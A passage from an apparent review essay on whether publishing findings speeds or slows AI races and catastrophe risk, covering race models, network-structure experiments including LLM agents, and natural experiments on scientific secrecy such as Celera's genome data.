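- **Effective hazard below 0.5.** Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing isn't. Compared with pacing, racing gives both firms an extra half unit of capability per unit of time, and each unit they gain together raises profits at a rate of *α* − *β* = 1. The danger is too small to outweigh this.
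- **Between 0.5 and 1.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, so each one's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- **Above 1.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm does better by holding back for a while.

The general cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Faster safety progress favours restraint because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as given, but if labs could raise it by sharing their safety findings, even labs that care only about profit would have a reason to share them. Sharing wouldn't guarantee restraint, since racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress gets to full speed.

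Pacing depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model after a fixed delay. A firm can then stop pacing and race unnoticed for the whole delay. If the delay is six months and *g* is 0.5, it builds a lead worth three months of work at full speed before its rival can respond. Pacing fails at any delay if the danger is too low, and can hold at any delay if the danger is high enough. At moderate levels of danger, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

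This makes the unreleased models described earlier a separate problem from what a lab might publish. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. A lab could do this without revealing any of its training methods.

Their conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams each make one choice they can't revise, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to gamble. Firms that keep choosing can use the same knowledge to punish each other for breaking away, and that threat can hold both back. Inspection may still not be enough at the very end. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race while the labs are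 developing their systems but makes the final breakout less stable.

### What a lab ignores when it hurries

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons for haste and works out how each changes when labs publish. His model covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

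Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also means running existing systems for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. A lab's *hurdle* is the smallest reduction for which it will accept that month, so a lab with a higher hurdle goes faster.

The hurdle is low under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, because the labs together lose only the cost of waiting a month for their money, which Gan puts at 0.25%. Two things raise the hurdle when three labs choose their shares separately.

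1. **The hazard externality.** A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only the loss of its own. A month of delay has to be three times as valuable before a lab will accept it, which raises the hurdle to 0.75%.
2. **The contest.** Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. In Gan's numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. This adds another 7.5 percentage points.

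The total is about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The general formula is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, and *κ* is how strongly early arrival is linked to winning.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
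|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing one of three competitors helps a good deal, but a common rule helps far more. With *N* = 1 the formula also gives 0.25%, so a single merged lab would go as slowly as several labs under a rule. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less. If it drops to the common-rule pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise by one firm would slow the others. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's value, and they would speed up if the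 prize were small enough.

Gan's calculations assume that each extra lab brings its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that labs split a fixed amount. Gan also tries a version in which each extra lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Each lab may then race less hard as the number of labs grows, but the total danger still rises as the number goes from one to five in all the cases he calculates.

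### If every lab published everything at once

Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs now work from one shared frontier, which removes both reasons for haste. There is no contest because no lab can get ahead. The hazard externality also disappears. In the closed race, a lab got the whole benefit of its speed but counted only a third of the harm. When three labs share everything, a lab's extra research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much, so the benefit and the harm are back in proportion. The labs end up at the same pace as under the common rule, without enforcement.

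This is the strongest formal argument for sharing capability findings, but it supports only part of the proponents' case. Konwinski and LeCun expect a more open field to be both faster and safer. In Gan's model, a more open field is safer because it is slower. The takeoff takes 69 months instead of 18, and capability research nearly stops. Anyone who wants both speed and safety would have to get the speed from something other than sharing capability findings.

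The slowdown also comes entirely from labs choosing to devote less computing power to capability research. If they published everything but kept half of their computing power on that research, out of habit or because their investors insisted, the takeoff in the model would still take 18 months and carry a 75% risk. A real takeoff could be shorter, because Gan averages the labs' contributions instead of adding them up, which leaves out any time they save by not repeating each other's work.

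Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of his ideal. Labs publish after a delay, which gives them a head start of the same length. By his formula, a six-month head start (the length of the embargo reported at Google DeepMind) multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Labs also keep some research private, which restores a reason to hurry. Finally, published findings reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

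Gan presents the numbers as inputs to a scenario, and the direction of the results is more trustworthy than any number in the table. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for less than half of the gap on average. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race at any strength of contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, but these should be lower than Gan's figure because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

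The model also qualifies the case for sharing safety findings. When safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up, which offsets part of the benefit. A 25% rise in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the higher productivities that Gan tries, speeding up cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the reduction remains, so better safety knowledge is still well worth having. Gan finds a similar pattern when labs have to spend more on safety, so he expects audits like those in the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 to lower risk without slowing the race.

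### Bostrom on money, leads and shared flaws

Bostrom's analysis of openness is mostly verbal. It considers who pays for the research and what happens when labs share a lot but not everything, both of which the race models simplify away.

His economic analysis starts from Schumpeter and Arrow's argument that exclusive profits pay for new research. If they are right, a rule forcing AI developers to be open could speed up the use of existing ideas but slow the arrival of new ones.

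Several things work against this. Open research would spare firms the cost of negotiating over overlapping patents, and it would reduce duplication. Firms would also keep doing some research of their own, because people who do no research find it hard to understand and use anyone else's. Because of these opposing effects, Bostrom left the question open for a general rule. He was more hopeful about a single lab that chooses to open up, since its decision doesn't affect other firms' legal rights. But in a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, philanthropic research can drive out more private research than it adds.

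Gan's result is close to the Schumpeter–Arrow argument with the opposite verdict. Labs that can't profit from being first invest less in capability research. Economists worried about growth call that underinvestment, but it may be what people worried about catastrophe want. So the incentive argument counts against the claim that openness makes AI advance faster and, if anything, supports the claim that openness makes AI safer.

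Bostrom, however, warns that openness about science and source code narrows leads. A short lead can leave no time to finish a safety mechanism, and it can also rule out any mechanism that hurts performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer with a long lead could accept that for a while, but one with a close rival might not.

Openness would also bring in more contenders. Bostrom sketches a simple model in which building AI takes a set number of key ideas and each researcher has the same chance per year of finding any one of them. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding a given idea in the time available, and a group of ten has about a 63% chance. If each has to find three ideas independently, the group is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is less than seven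 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore gives small organisations a better chance of arriving first, which spreads power more widely but also makes it harder for everyone to agree to stop.

Developers who share code and algorithms will also build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw. That is a problem for people who hope that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Closed labs waste effort by solving the same problem separately, but their systems may fail in different ways.

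Publishing a capability finding helps the laggard catch up, whereas publishing a safety technique makes the outcome safer whoever wins and does little to change who wins. Bostrom adds that outsiders, who don't profit from a lab's success, are more likely than its own staff to work on safety, so giving them access could shift the balance of effort toward safety as well as add to the total. Gan's give-back reduces the benefit of safety findings but doesn't reverse it. When a safety technique also makes a model more useful, publishing it would narrow leads too, which makes the two kinds of finding harder to separate.

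### Which assumptions divide them

In most of the models, apart from the exceptions already described, adding rival labs increases the danger. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share the premise that coming first brings a large private reward. None of them includes the downsides of merging, such as bureaucracy or a dangerous concentration of power. They also leave out outsiders who find flaws a lab missed, so they can't be used to test the claim that more people checking would catch more dangers.

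The models disagree about sharing mainly because they assume different amounts of it. In Gan's model, labs share everything immediately, so none can lead. In Bostrom's, they share enough to bring them closer together, but one can still pull ahead at the end. Partial sharing could be worse than either extreme, because it shortens the leads that let labs be cautious while keeping the prize that encourages them to rush. The fourth row of the first table shows how dangerous this can be. If so, sharing a little more about capabilities might increase the danger, even though sharing everything would reduce it.

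Gan and Bostrom also make different assumptions about whether labs that share their findings can still outpace each other. In Gan's model, these labs all finish at the same time. Bostrom expects differences in computing power and data to remain, so a lab with far more chips could still use everyone's published methods to finish first. Frontier training runs cost billions of dollars, so Bostrom's assumption looks closer to the present industry.

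Finally, the labs in Gan's model all believe in the danger and all have the same amount to lose. Full publication slows them down because each one, on reflection, would rather wait. Bostrom worries about a developer who thinks the risk is imaginary. Such a developer has no reason to slow down whether or not labs publish, and if they do, it starts with everything the careful labs have learned.

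## Experiments and simulations on connected and separated groups

The race models treat research as something a lab buys with computing power, and they mostly leave out whether labs work on the same idea or different ones. That choice matters a great deal for progress, and it is easier to study because researchers can simulate groups that share more or less information, or form such groups from volunteers, and see which find better answers.

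### Three labs and three approaches

Suppose three labs want to solve the same problem and three approaches look equally good. The labs don't talk, so each picks an approach at random. In 6 of the 27 possible combinations, the labs pick three different approaches. In 18, exactly two labs pick the same one, and in 3, all three do. On average the labs cover 2.11 approaches, so 0.89 labs' worth of work, about 30% of the total, is duplication.

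With *n* labs and *m* approaches, the average number covered is *m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ):

| Labs | Approaches | Covered on average | Effort duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.11 | 30% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.88 | 64% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.71 | 10% |
| 8 | 10 | 5.70 | 29% |

Adding labs that don't communicate with each other covers more approaches but also wastes more effort. The waste is smaller when there are many plausible approaches to try.

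If the three labs announced their plans, they could each take a different approach and avoid duplicating work. But sharing early results as well could lead them all to the same wrong approach. Suppose only one approach will work, and when one lab gets an encouraging result, the other two switch to its approach. If early results are no better than chance at identifying the right approach, the probability that any lab is still on it is 33%, compared with 70% if the labs had never communicated. Copying the first encouraging result gives better odds than not communicating only if such results identify the right approach more than 70% of the time.

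So it matters what the labs exchange and how they react to it. In this example, sharing plans is harmless, but sharing early results is dangerous if all the labs rush to pursue them.

### Two treatments and an unlucky result

Researchers can lose a good idea even when each of them reasons sensibly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

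Suppose four researchers can use an old treatment or a new one. The new one is better, but two tests of it happen to come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting two is 16%. When all four researchers see both results and update by Bayes' rule, even the most optimistic one lowers her probability that the new treatment is better from 0.66 to 0.46. All four then use the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. Had the most optimistic researcher seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and tested the new treatment again.

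Zollman then simulated larger groups. The old method succeeds half the time and the new one 50.1% of the time, though the researchers don't know which is better. Every round works like this:

1. Each researcher uses whichever method she currently thinks is better, 1,000 times.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she has a link to.
3. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

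Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a *cycle*, each researcher sees two neighbours' results. A *wheel* adds one researcher linked to everybody, and in a *complete network* everybody sees all the results. A run ended when everybody used the old method, or when everybody was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better. Over 10,000 runs of each network, the cycle ended on the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. The wheel fell between them in both accuracy and speed.

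Zollman tried every possible network for groups of up to six and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. In a dense network, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. After disappointing results, four times as many researchers changed method in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. But good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network, so the group takes longer to settle.

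The most reliable groups were still connected. In four of the best five six-person networks, cutting any link would have split the group. Researchers in such a group still hear about a good method eventually. In Zollman's later model, from 2010, sparse links help because they preserve differences of opinion for a while. Stubborn researchers can also preserve those differences, even if they see everyone's results. But a group that is both stubborn and sparsely connected may never agree on the right answer.

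### When separation only costs time

A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two methods is tiny. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with larger differences, larger groups and different amounts of data. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below 2% when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared when that rate was 52.5%.

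Larger groups also gained less from having fewer connections. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and the cycle found it in all of them. For that gain of less than one percentage point, the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Separation therefore helps most when there are few researchers, little data per round and only a small difference to detect. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better than having researchers share less. A community can demand more evidence before it gives up on a method, or have some members keep testing the unpopular one. They also discuss a related 2016 model in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When researchers do this often enough, the complete network does better than the cycle.

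Frontier AI partly fits the difficult case. There are few labs, and each can afford only a few of the largest training runs, so one unlucky run might discredit a good method. But labs can first test many ideas cheaply on small models, and an idea that doubles a model's efficiency is much easier to recognise than a treatment that works 50.1% of the time. Zollman's result is therefore a weak reason for labs to keep their findings from each other in most everyday capability research.

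### Getting stuck on a good solution

Most research involves more than choosing between two known methods. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulates 100 agents searching for a good combination of many choices. Each agent can copy a better solution from a neighbour or change one of its own choices at random. The problem is "rugged", meaning that an agent can reach a solution that no single change improves, even though a very different combination would be better.

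Agents in well-connected networks did better at first because good solutions spread quickly. Over the long run they did worse, because everyone had settled on the same good solution before anyone found a better one.

*Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf, 2014) tested how much this depends on the problem's difficulty. In their version, a solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and a parameter *K* sets how many other choices affect the value of each one. At *K* = 0, an agent can improve each choice separately. At *K* = 19, every choice interacts with every other, so knowing a good solution is almost no help in finding a better one. They compared agents arranged in a line with agents who were all connected to one another, using 100 random problems at each level of *K* and 100 runs per problem.

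The line network found better solutions in the long run only on moderately difficult problems. On easy problems both networks found the best solution, and on very hard ones a neighbour's solution was little use. The pattern was the same when the agents had to find the shortest route between up to 20 cities.

Herrmann and colleagues counted how often at least one agent found the best solution, while Lazer and Friedman averaged all the agents' scores. The first measure often suits research better, because one group's discovery can eventually benefit everyone if the group shares it. If a lab keeps the best solution secret, the rest of the field is left with a worse one.

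### What people do with a neighbour's answer

Lazer and Friedman's prediction failed its best-known test with people. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 searched for oil on a hidden map. In each of 15 rounds, players chose where to drill, then saw their own earnings and the drilling spots and earnings of three other players. Each group was connected in one of eight networks, in which the average distance between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the set-up in detail.

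Groups that shared information did better on average than people searching independently, and groups with shorter paths between members did better than those with longer ones. In a reanalysis of 232 of the games, each extra step of average distance lowered scores by 4.65 points per player per round. The gap between the best- and worst-connected networks was therefore nearly 8 points. The result is clear if each game counts separately (*p* = 0.010), but less so if each of the eight networks counts as one observation (*p* = 0.082).

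The experiment tested something narrower than whether openness helps, although it is often read as showing that it does. Every player in every network saw exactly three others, so the networks differed in how fast news travelled, not in how much each player could see. Faster news let players earn more from good spots, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that Mason and Watts found no significant difference in how often groups located the best one.

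People also didn't copy as faithfully as the simulated agents. Mason and Watts thought that partial, noisy copying preserved enough variety for fast communication to help. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) report more generally that the effect of connection depends on how members copy. Poorly connected groups do better when members copy whoever has the highest score, while well-connected groups do better when members copy the most common solution among their contacts.

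Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) reports an experiment closer to AI research, in which 180 people competed in groups of 10 or 20 to build better statistical models. In each of 16 trials, a group with an efficient network and a group with an inefficient, less connected one worked on the same problem. The less connected group found the better solution every time. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, which is close to the kind of copying that favours sparse networks in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations. This may be why the result differs from Mason and Watts's.

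AI labs probably copy more like the people in these competitions than like the oil drillers. Public benchmarks show which model scores highest, and a lab has little reason to adopt a method just because it is common.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people with different skills who can not only copy each other but also work together on solutions that neither could have found alone. Sparse networks still do best when people mostly copy, but fully connected ones do best when people mostly collaborate. Groups can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. Reading a rival's paper is closer to copying, while a joint project could involve either. The model therefore gives some support to LeCun's idea of a worldwide collaborative effort, but much less to publication alone.

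### Finding facts and finding explanations

*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) used a whodunit task to measure separately how people gather clues and how they form theories of who did it. Participants worked in 16-person networks that differed in *clustering*, the degree to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. They could look for facts, share them, and register theories.

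Clustering helped people gather facts but reduced the variety of their theories. People in tight clusters knew what their contacts had already found, so they searched for something else. The working paper *Facts and Figuring* (2014) reports that a network made of tight clusters collected significantly less redundant information than the two unclustered networks. But people in the clusters saw each other's theories and tended to settle on the same one, so the unclustered networks produced significantly more distinct theories. Overall, the clustered networks solved the problem best.

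The finding suggests that AI labs could benefit from sharing facts while keeping their theories separate. A failed training run, a measurement or a newly discovered flaw is mostly a fact, and sharing it spares others from finding it again. A lab's belief about which design will lead to more capable AI is closer to a theory, and if every lab hears the leading lab's belief, they may all pursue the same design. However, a list of failed runs also reveals a lot about what a lab believes. The experiment also lacked the rivalry that exists between labs, since participants could gain nothing by hiding a clue to make someone else lose.

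### Taking breaks from each other

Groups can also vary when they share. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer had groups of three people work on a route-planning problem over several rounds. Some people always saw the others' solutions, some never did, and some saw them only in certain rounds.

People who never saw each other's work often found the best route, but their average solution was poor. People in constant contact had better solutions on average but found the best route less often, because they explored less. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as the isolated people, and their average solution was about as good as that of the constantly connected groups. Solutions improved most when people saw each other's work after a period apart. The researchers attribute the benefit to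 the breaks, which let people explore independently again.

A delay before publication might have a similar effect on labs. Six months of private work followed by full publication looks more like the intermittent condition than like permanent secrecy, though nobody has tested breaks of that length. The contact is as necessary as the break, so a lab that publishes nothing gives its rivals time to work independently but withholds the results that would help everyone improve.

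### Disclosure during the work or only at the end

In most of these experiments the participants had little to lose by sharing. Boudreau and Lakhani's field experiment is more useful on incentives, because the participants were competing. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015), they divided 733 people into matched, independent groups that worked on the same bioinformatics problem, improving software for analysing genetic data. In some groups, participants disclosed their solutions during the contest and competitors could reuse them, while in others the solutions stayed secret until the end.

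Boudreau and Lakhani compared the two on several measures:

- **Entry and effort.** Fewer people took part when they had to disclose during the work, and they put in less effort.
- **Variety.** Participants who could see each other's work concentrated on the approaches that were already scoring well. Those working in secret made more independent choices and experimented more, both individually and as a group.
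- **Quality.** Average performance was nevertheless higher with disclosure during the work. People did less, but more of what they did went into approaches that worked. Secrecy produced a wider spread of good and bad solutions.

The contest's results are direct evidence for both sides of the argument about openness. Effort fell, as Schumpeter and Arrow's reasoning predicts, and reuse brought gains, as Konwinski and LeCun expect. In this contest, the gains from reuse outweighed the loss of effort on average.

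The balance could be different for AI. The contest was short and had a well-defined score, so people could quickly tell which approach to copy. On a longer problem with no reliable score, the abandoned approaches might have mattered more. The loss of effort could also be larger or smaller. A lab that has spent billions on data centres can't quit as easily as a volunteer who dislikes the rules, though its investors might refuse to fund more of them.

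Even the secretive groups in this experiment disclosed their solutions at the end, so the results are about when to disclose and can't support never disclosing.

### When the researchers are AI agents

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so it matters whether groups of agents behave like groups of people. He and colleagues gave the oil-drilling task to groups of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They used Mason and Watts's eight networks with new maps and ran 480 games with each kind of agent.

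With the ordinary instructions, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first moves were at the exact centre of the map, so sixteen agents had explored no more than one would have before they exchanged any information. He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first spot at random, and the average payoff rose by 9.44 points. By comparison, the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points for any type of agent. Shorter network paths helped the randomised agents significantly but made no clear difference to the others.

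The agents also copied more than people did. Between 77% and 86% of their later moves landed close to a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% of people's. By the last round, the agents were usually two or three squares apart, while the people were still about ten apart. The agents copied less wisely too, since people who copied more tended to earn more, and this link was much weaker among agents.

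This undermines the three-lab example's assumption that each lab chooses independently. Labs whose agents run on the same or similar models could make the same choice without communicating, and the duplicated share could then be far above 30%. Keeping labs apart protects variety only if they think differently to begin with. However, He and colleagues tested one fairly small model with one set of instructions, so newer models may make more varied choices on their own. The remedy also took very little effort, and a lab that knows about the problem can assign its agents different starting points.

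### From groups of sixteen to frontier labs

The trade-off between variety and exchange probably carries over to AI labs, because it appears in several simulations and in experiments with people and doesn't depend on the details of oil maps or whodunits. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reviews this literature and argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer. These include sparse networks, imperfect copying and personal stubbornness.

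The sizes of the effects don't carry over to AI labs, because a person in these experiments holds one solution at a time, whereas a lab with thousands of staff can pursue dozens. Even if all the labs shared everything, teams inside each lab could continue with unpopular approaches. So variety doesn't require separate companies, and a single pooled project could preserve it by funding rival teams and waiting before comparing their results. But a lab can also lose variety quickly, since one executive can move all of it to a single approach faster than a network of independent researchers would converge on one.

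Copying is also slower outside these experiments. An oil driller can copy a neighbour in one move, but a lab that reads about a rival's method may need months of work and a lot of computing power to reproduce it. Like a sparse network, this delay gives other approaches time to develop. Publishing only a paper leaves most of the delay in place. Releasing code and weights removes much of it, and capable AI agents could shorten what is left.

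Incentives are a larger obstacle. According to the review, most apparent exceptions to its principle involve either problems simple enough to solve by trial and error or team members whose goals conflict. Rival labs clearly fit the second case. A lab in a race may copy the leader because falling behind would hurt it, even if trying something else would teach the field more.

None of these studies includes a hazard, either. A driller who picks a bad oil well loses some points, but nobody else is affected, and a group that reaches the top of the landscape sooner is counted as doing better. If the top of the landscape were a system its makers couldn't control, reaching it sooner would be a failure. The studies can therefore help show whether exchange speeds up capability research, but not whether faster research is safer.

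The trade-off between speed and reliability looks different for safety research. Bostrom's worry about shared flaws applies to safety methods too, and a flawed one could do far more damage than a slightly inferior drug. Zollman's sparse networks are attractive because they are less likely to settle on the wrong method. But they are also slow, and a reliable answer is of little use if labs have already deployed a dangerous system.

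## Natural experiments on openness in other sciences

Unlike people drilling for imaginary oil, working scientists have careers and investors to worry about. Occasionally an outside event opens or closes part of their field while leaving a similar part alone. Economists can then measure how research changed in each part and treat the difference as the effect of the event. For example, if citations rose by 50% where access became easier and by 20% elsewhere, they would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to easier access. This works only if the two parts would otherwise have developed alike, so much of the effort in these studies goes into finding a fair comparison.

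### Easier access to existing discoveries

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held intellectual property rights over certain genetically engineered mice, including strains prone to cancer. Late in the decade, agreements with the US National Institutes of Health made these mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to specific scientific papers, then compared how much later research built on papers about mice the agreements covered with how much built on papers about other engineered mice.

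Citations to papers on the newly opened mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others, according to a summary of an early draft in Williams (2010), *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Murray and colleagues also found that new researchers entered the field and research became more varied. That seems to conflict with the experiments in which people who saw each other's work became more alike, but the mice were tools for asking questions, whereas the oil drillers were sharing answers. Access to an AI model might likewise increase variety, even if news that a rival's design is winning would reduce it.

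A much larger release happened in 1956, when the Bell telephone company settled an antitrust lawsuit. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the telecommunications equipment market. Under the settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other owners and compared how many later inventions built on each. In a 2017 version of the study, they estimated that the number of inventions building on Bell's patents rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies.

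The lasting gains all came outside telecommunications. Bell still ran most of the telephone network and made its own equipment, so newcomers probably had few customers for theirs. Free methods might likewise do little for an AI start-up that can't get enough computing power to use them.

Anyone could read Bell's patents before 1956, and scientists already knew about DuPont's mice. Only the cost of using the patents and mice changed. An unpublished training method is different because outsiders may not know it exists.

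### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours, whereas earlier US policy had allowed six months. A laboratory that broke these *Bermuda rules* could expect it to count against its next grant application.

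In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project then moved its finishing date up to 2003 and decided to release a rougher draft first, a change that many observers attributed to the competition. Both groups published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project finished in April 2003.

For up to two years, Celera therefore held data on some genes that nobody else had sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but users couldn't pass it on and companies needed a licence to sell anything based on it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would soon release the same sequences. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said, "They didn't want to wait for it."

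Williams followed the 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first, about 6% of all the known human genes in the data. The simplest comparison is with 2,851 other genes that the public project released in 2001:

| | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Well-established link to a trait or disease | 4.6% | 7.3% |
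| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps overstate the effect of Celera's restrictions. The public project had deliberately targeted some genes with known medical value, so Celera's genes were already less promising. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

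She then used two comparisons that depend less on how promising each gene was. In the first, she followed the same genes over time. After a gene left Celera's control, it got about 0.11 more publications a year than it otherwise would have, a large gain given that the average gene gets 0.24. In the second, she looked only at Celera's genes, of which the public project re-sequenced 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier publications didn't predict which genes came first, so the timing was close to random. Research on the second group picked up a year later, but knowledge about those genes never caught up. This is consistent with each extra year of restriction permanently losing a year's research. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

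The fall in academic papers is surprising, because Celera let academics use the data. Williams suggests that uncertainty about the terms put people off. One scientist wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had to describe an idea to get a licence from Celera, which was developing gene-based products of its own. Outsiders who test a closed AI model under its developer's terms may have similar doubts, especially if the developer wants a say in what they publish. A lab could therefore discourage safety research that it has formally allowed.

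The 20 to 30% may still exaggerate how much science lost. If scientists would have written ten papers on each of two genes, but one of them writes a paper on the open gene instead of the restricted one, the open gene ends up with eleven papers and the restricted gene with nine. That is a gap of 18%, although the total is still twenty. Williams acknowledges that some of her effect could come from such switching, and the same problem affects the comparisons of mice and of Bell's patents. Switching can still do harm by moving people from the best project to the second best, but it does less harm than abandoning research altogether.

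### Patents that made little difference

Later work on formal gene patents found much less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) linked successful and unsuccessful patent applications to the gene sequences they claimed, then measured the scientific research and commercial investment that followed. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading.

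Sampat and Williams used two methods to separate the effect of a gene patent from how promising the gene was. *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation* (Ouellette, 2015) describes one of them, which relies on differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, so which examiner an applicant gets affects whether a gene is patented but is unrelated to how promising the gene is. The results of both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

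This can be consistent with the Celera result, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly, while Celera's contracts stopped people from sharing the data. Researchers may also find it easier to ignore a patent than a contract they have signed. The AI industry, for example, built on the published transformer paper despite Google's patents. Frontier labs protect their methods mainly by not publishing them, so the Celera result is probably the better guide to the effects of their secrecy.

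### Secrecy orders and a scientific boycott

The US Patent and Trademark Office went further than Celera, whose data was at least visible. During the Second World War it issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, barring the inventors from disclosing their inventions or filing for patents abroad. The office lifted the orders together at the end of the war, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed hidden for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

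In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used these orders to study how secrecy affects later research, and found that inventions kept secret longer received fewer citations in later patents. ITIF, an American think tank, summarized an earlier draft in its *Fact of the Week* (2019), reporting that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Inventions filed five years apart may differ in other ways, so secrecy might not explain the whole gap. While in force, the orders also kept firms from selling the inventions.

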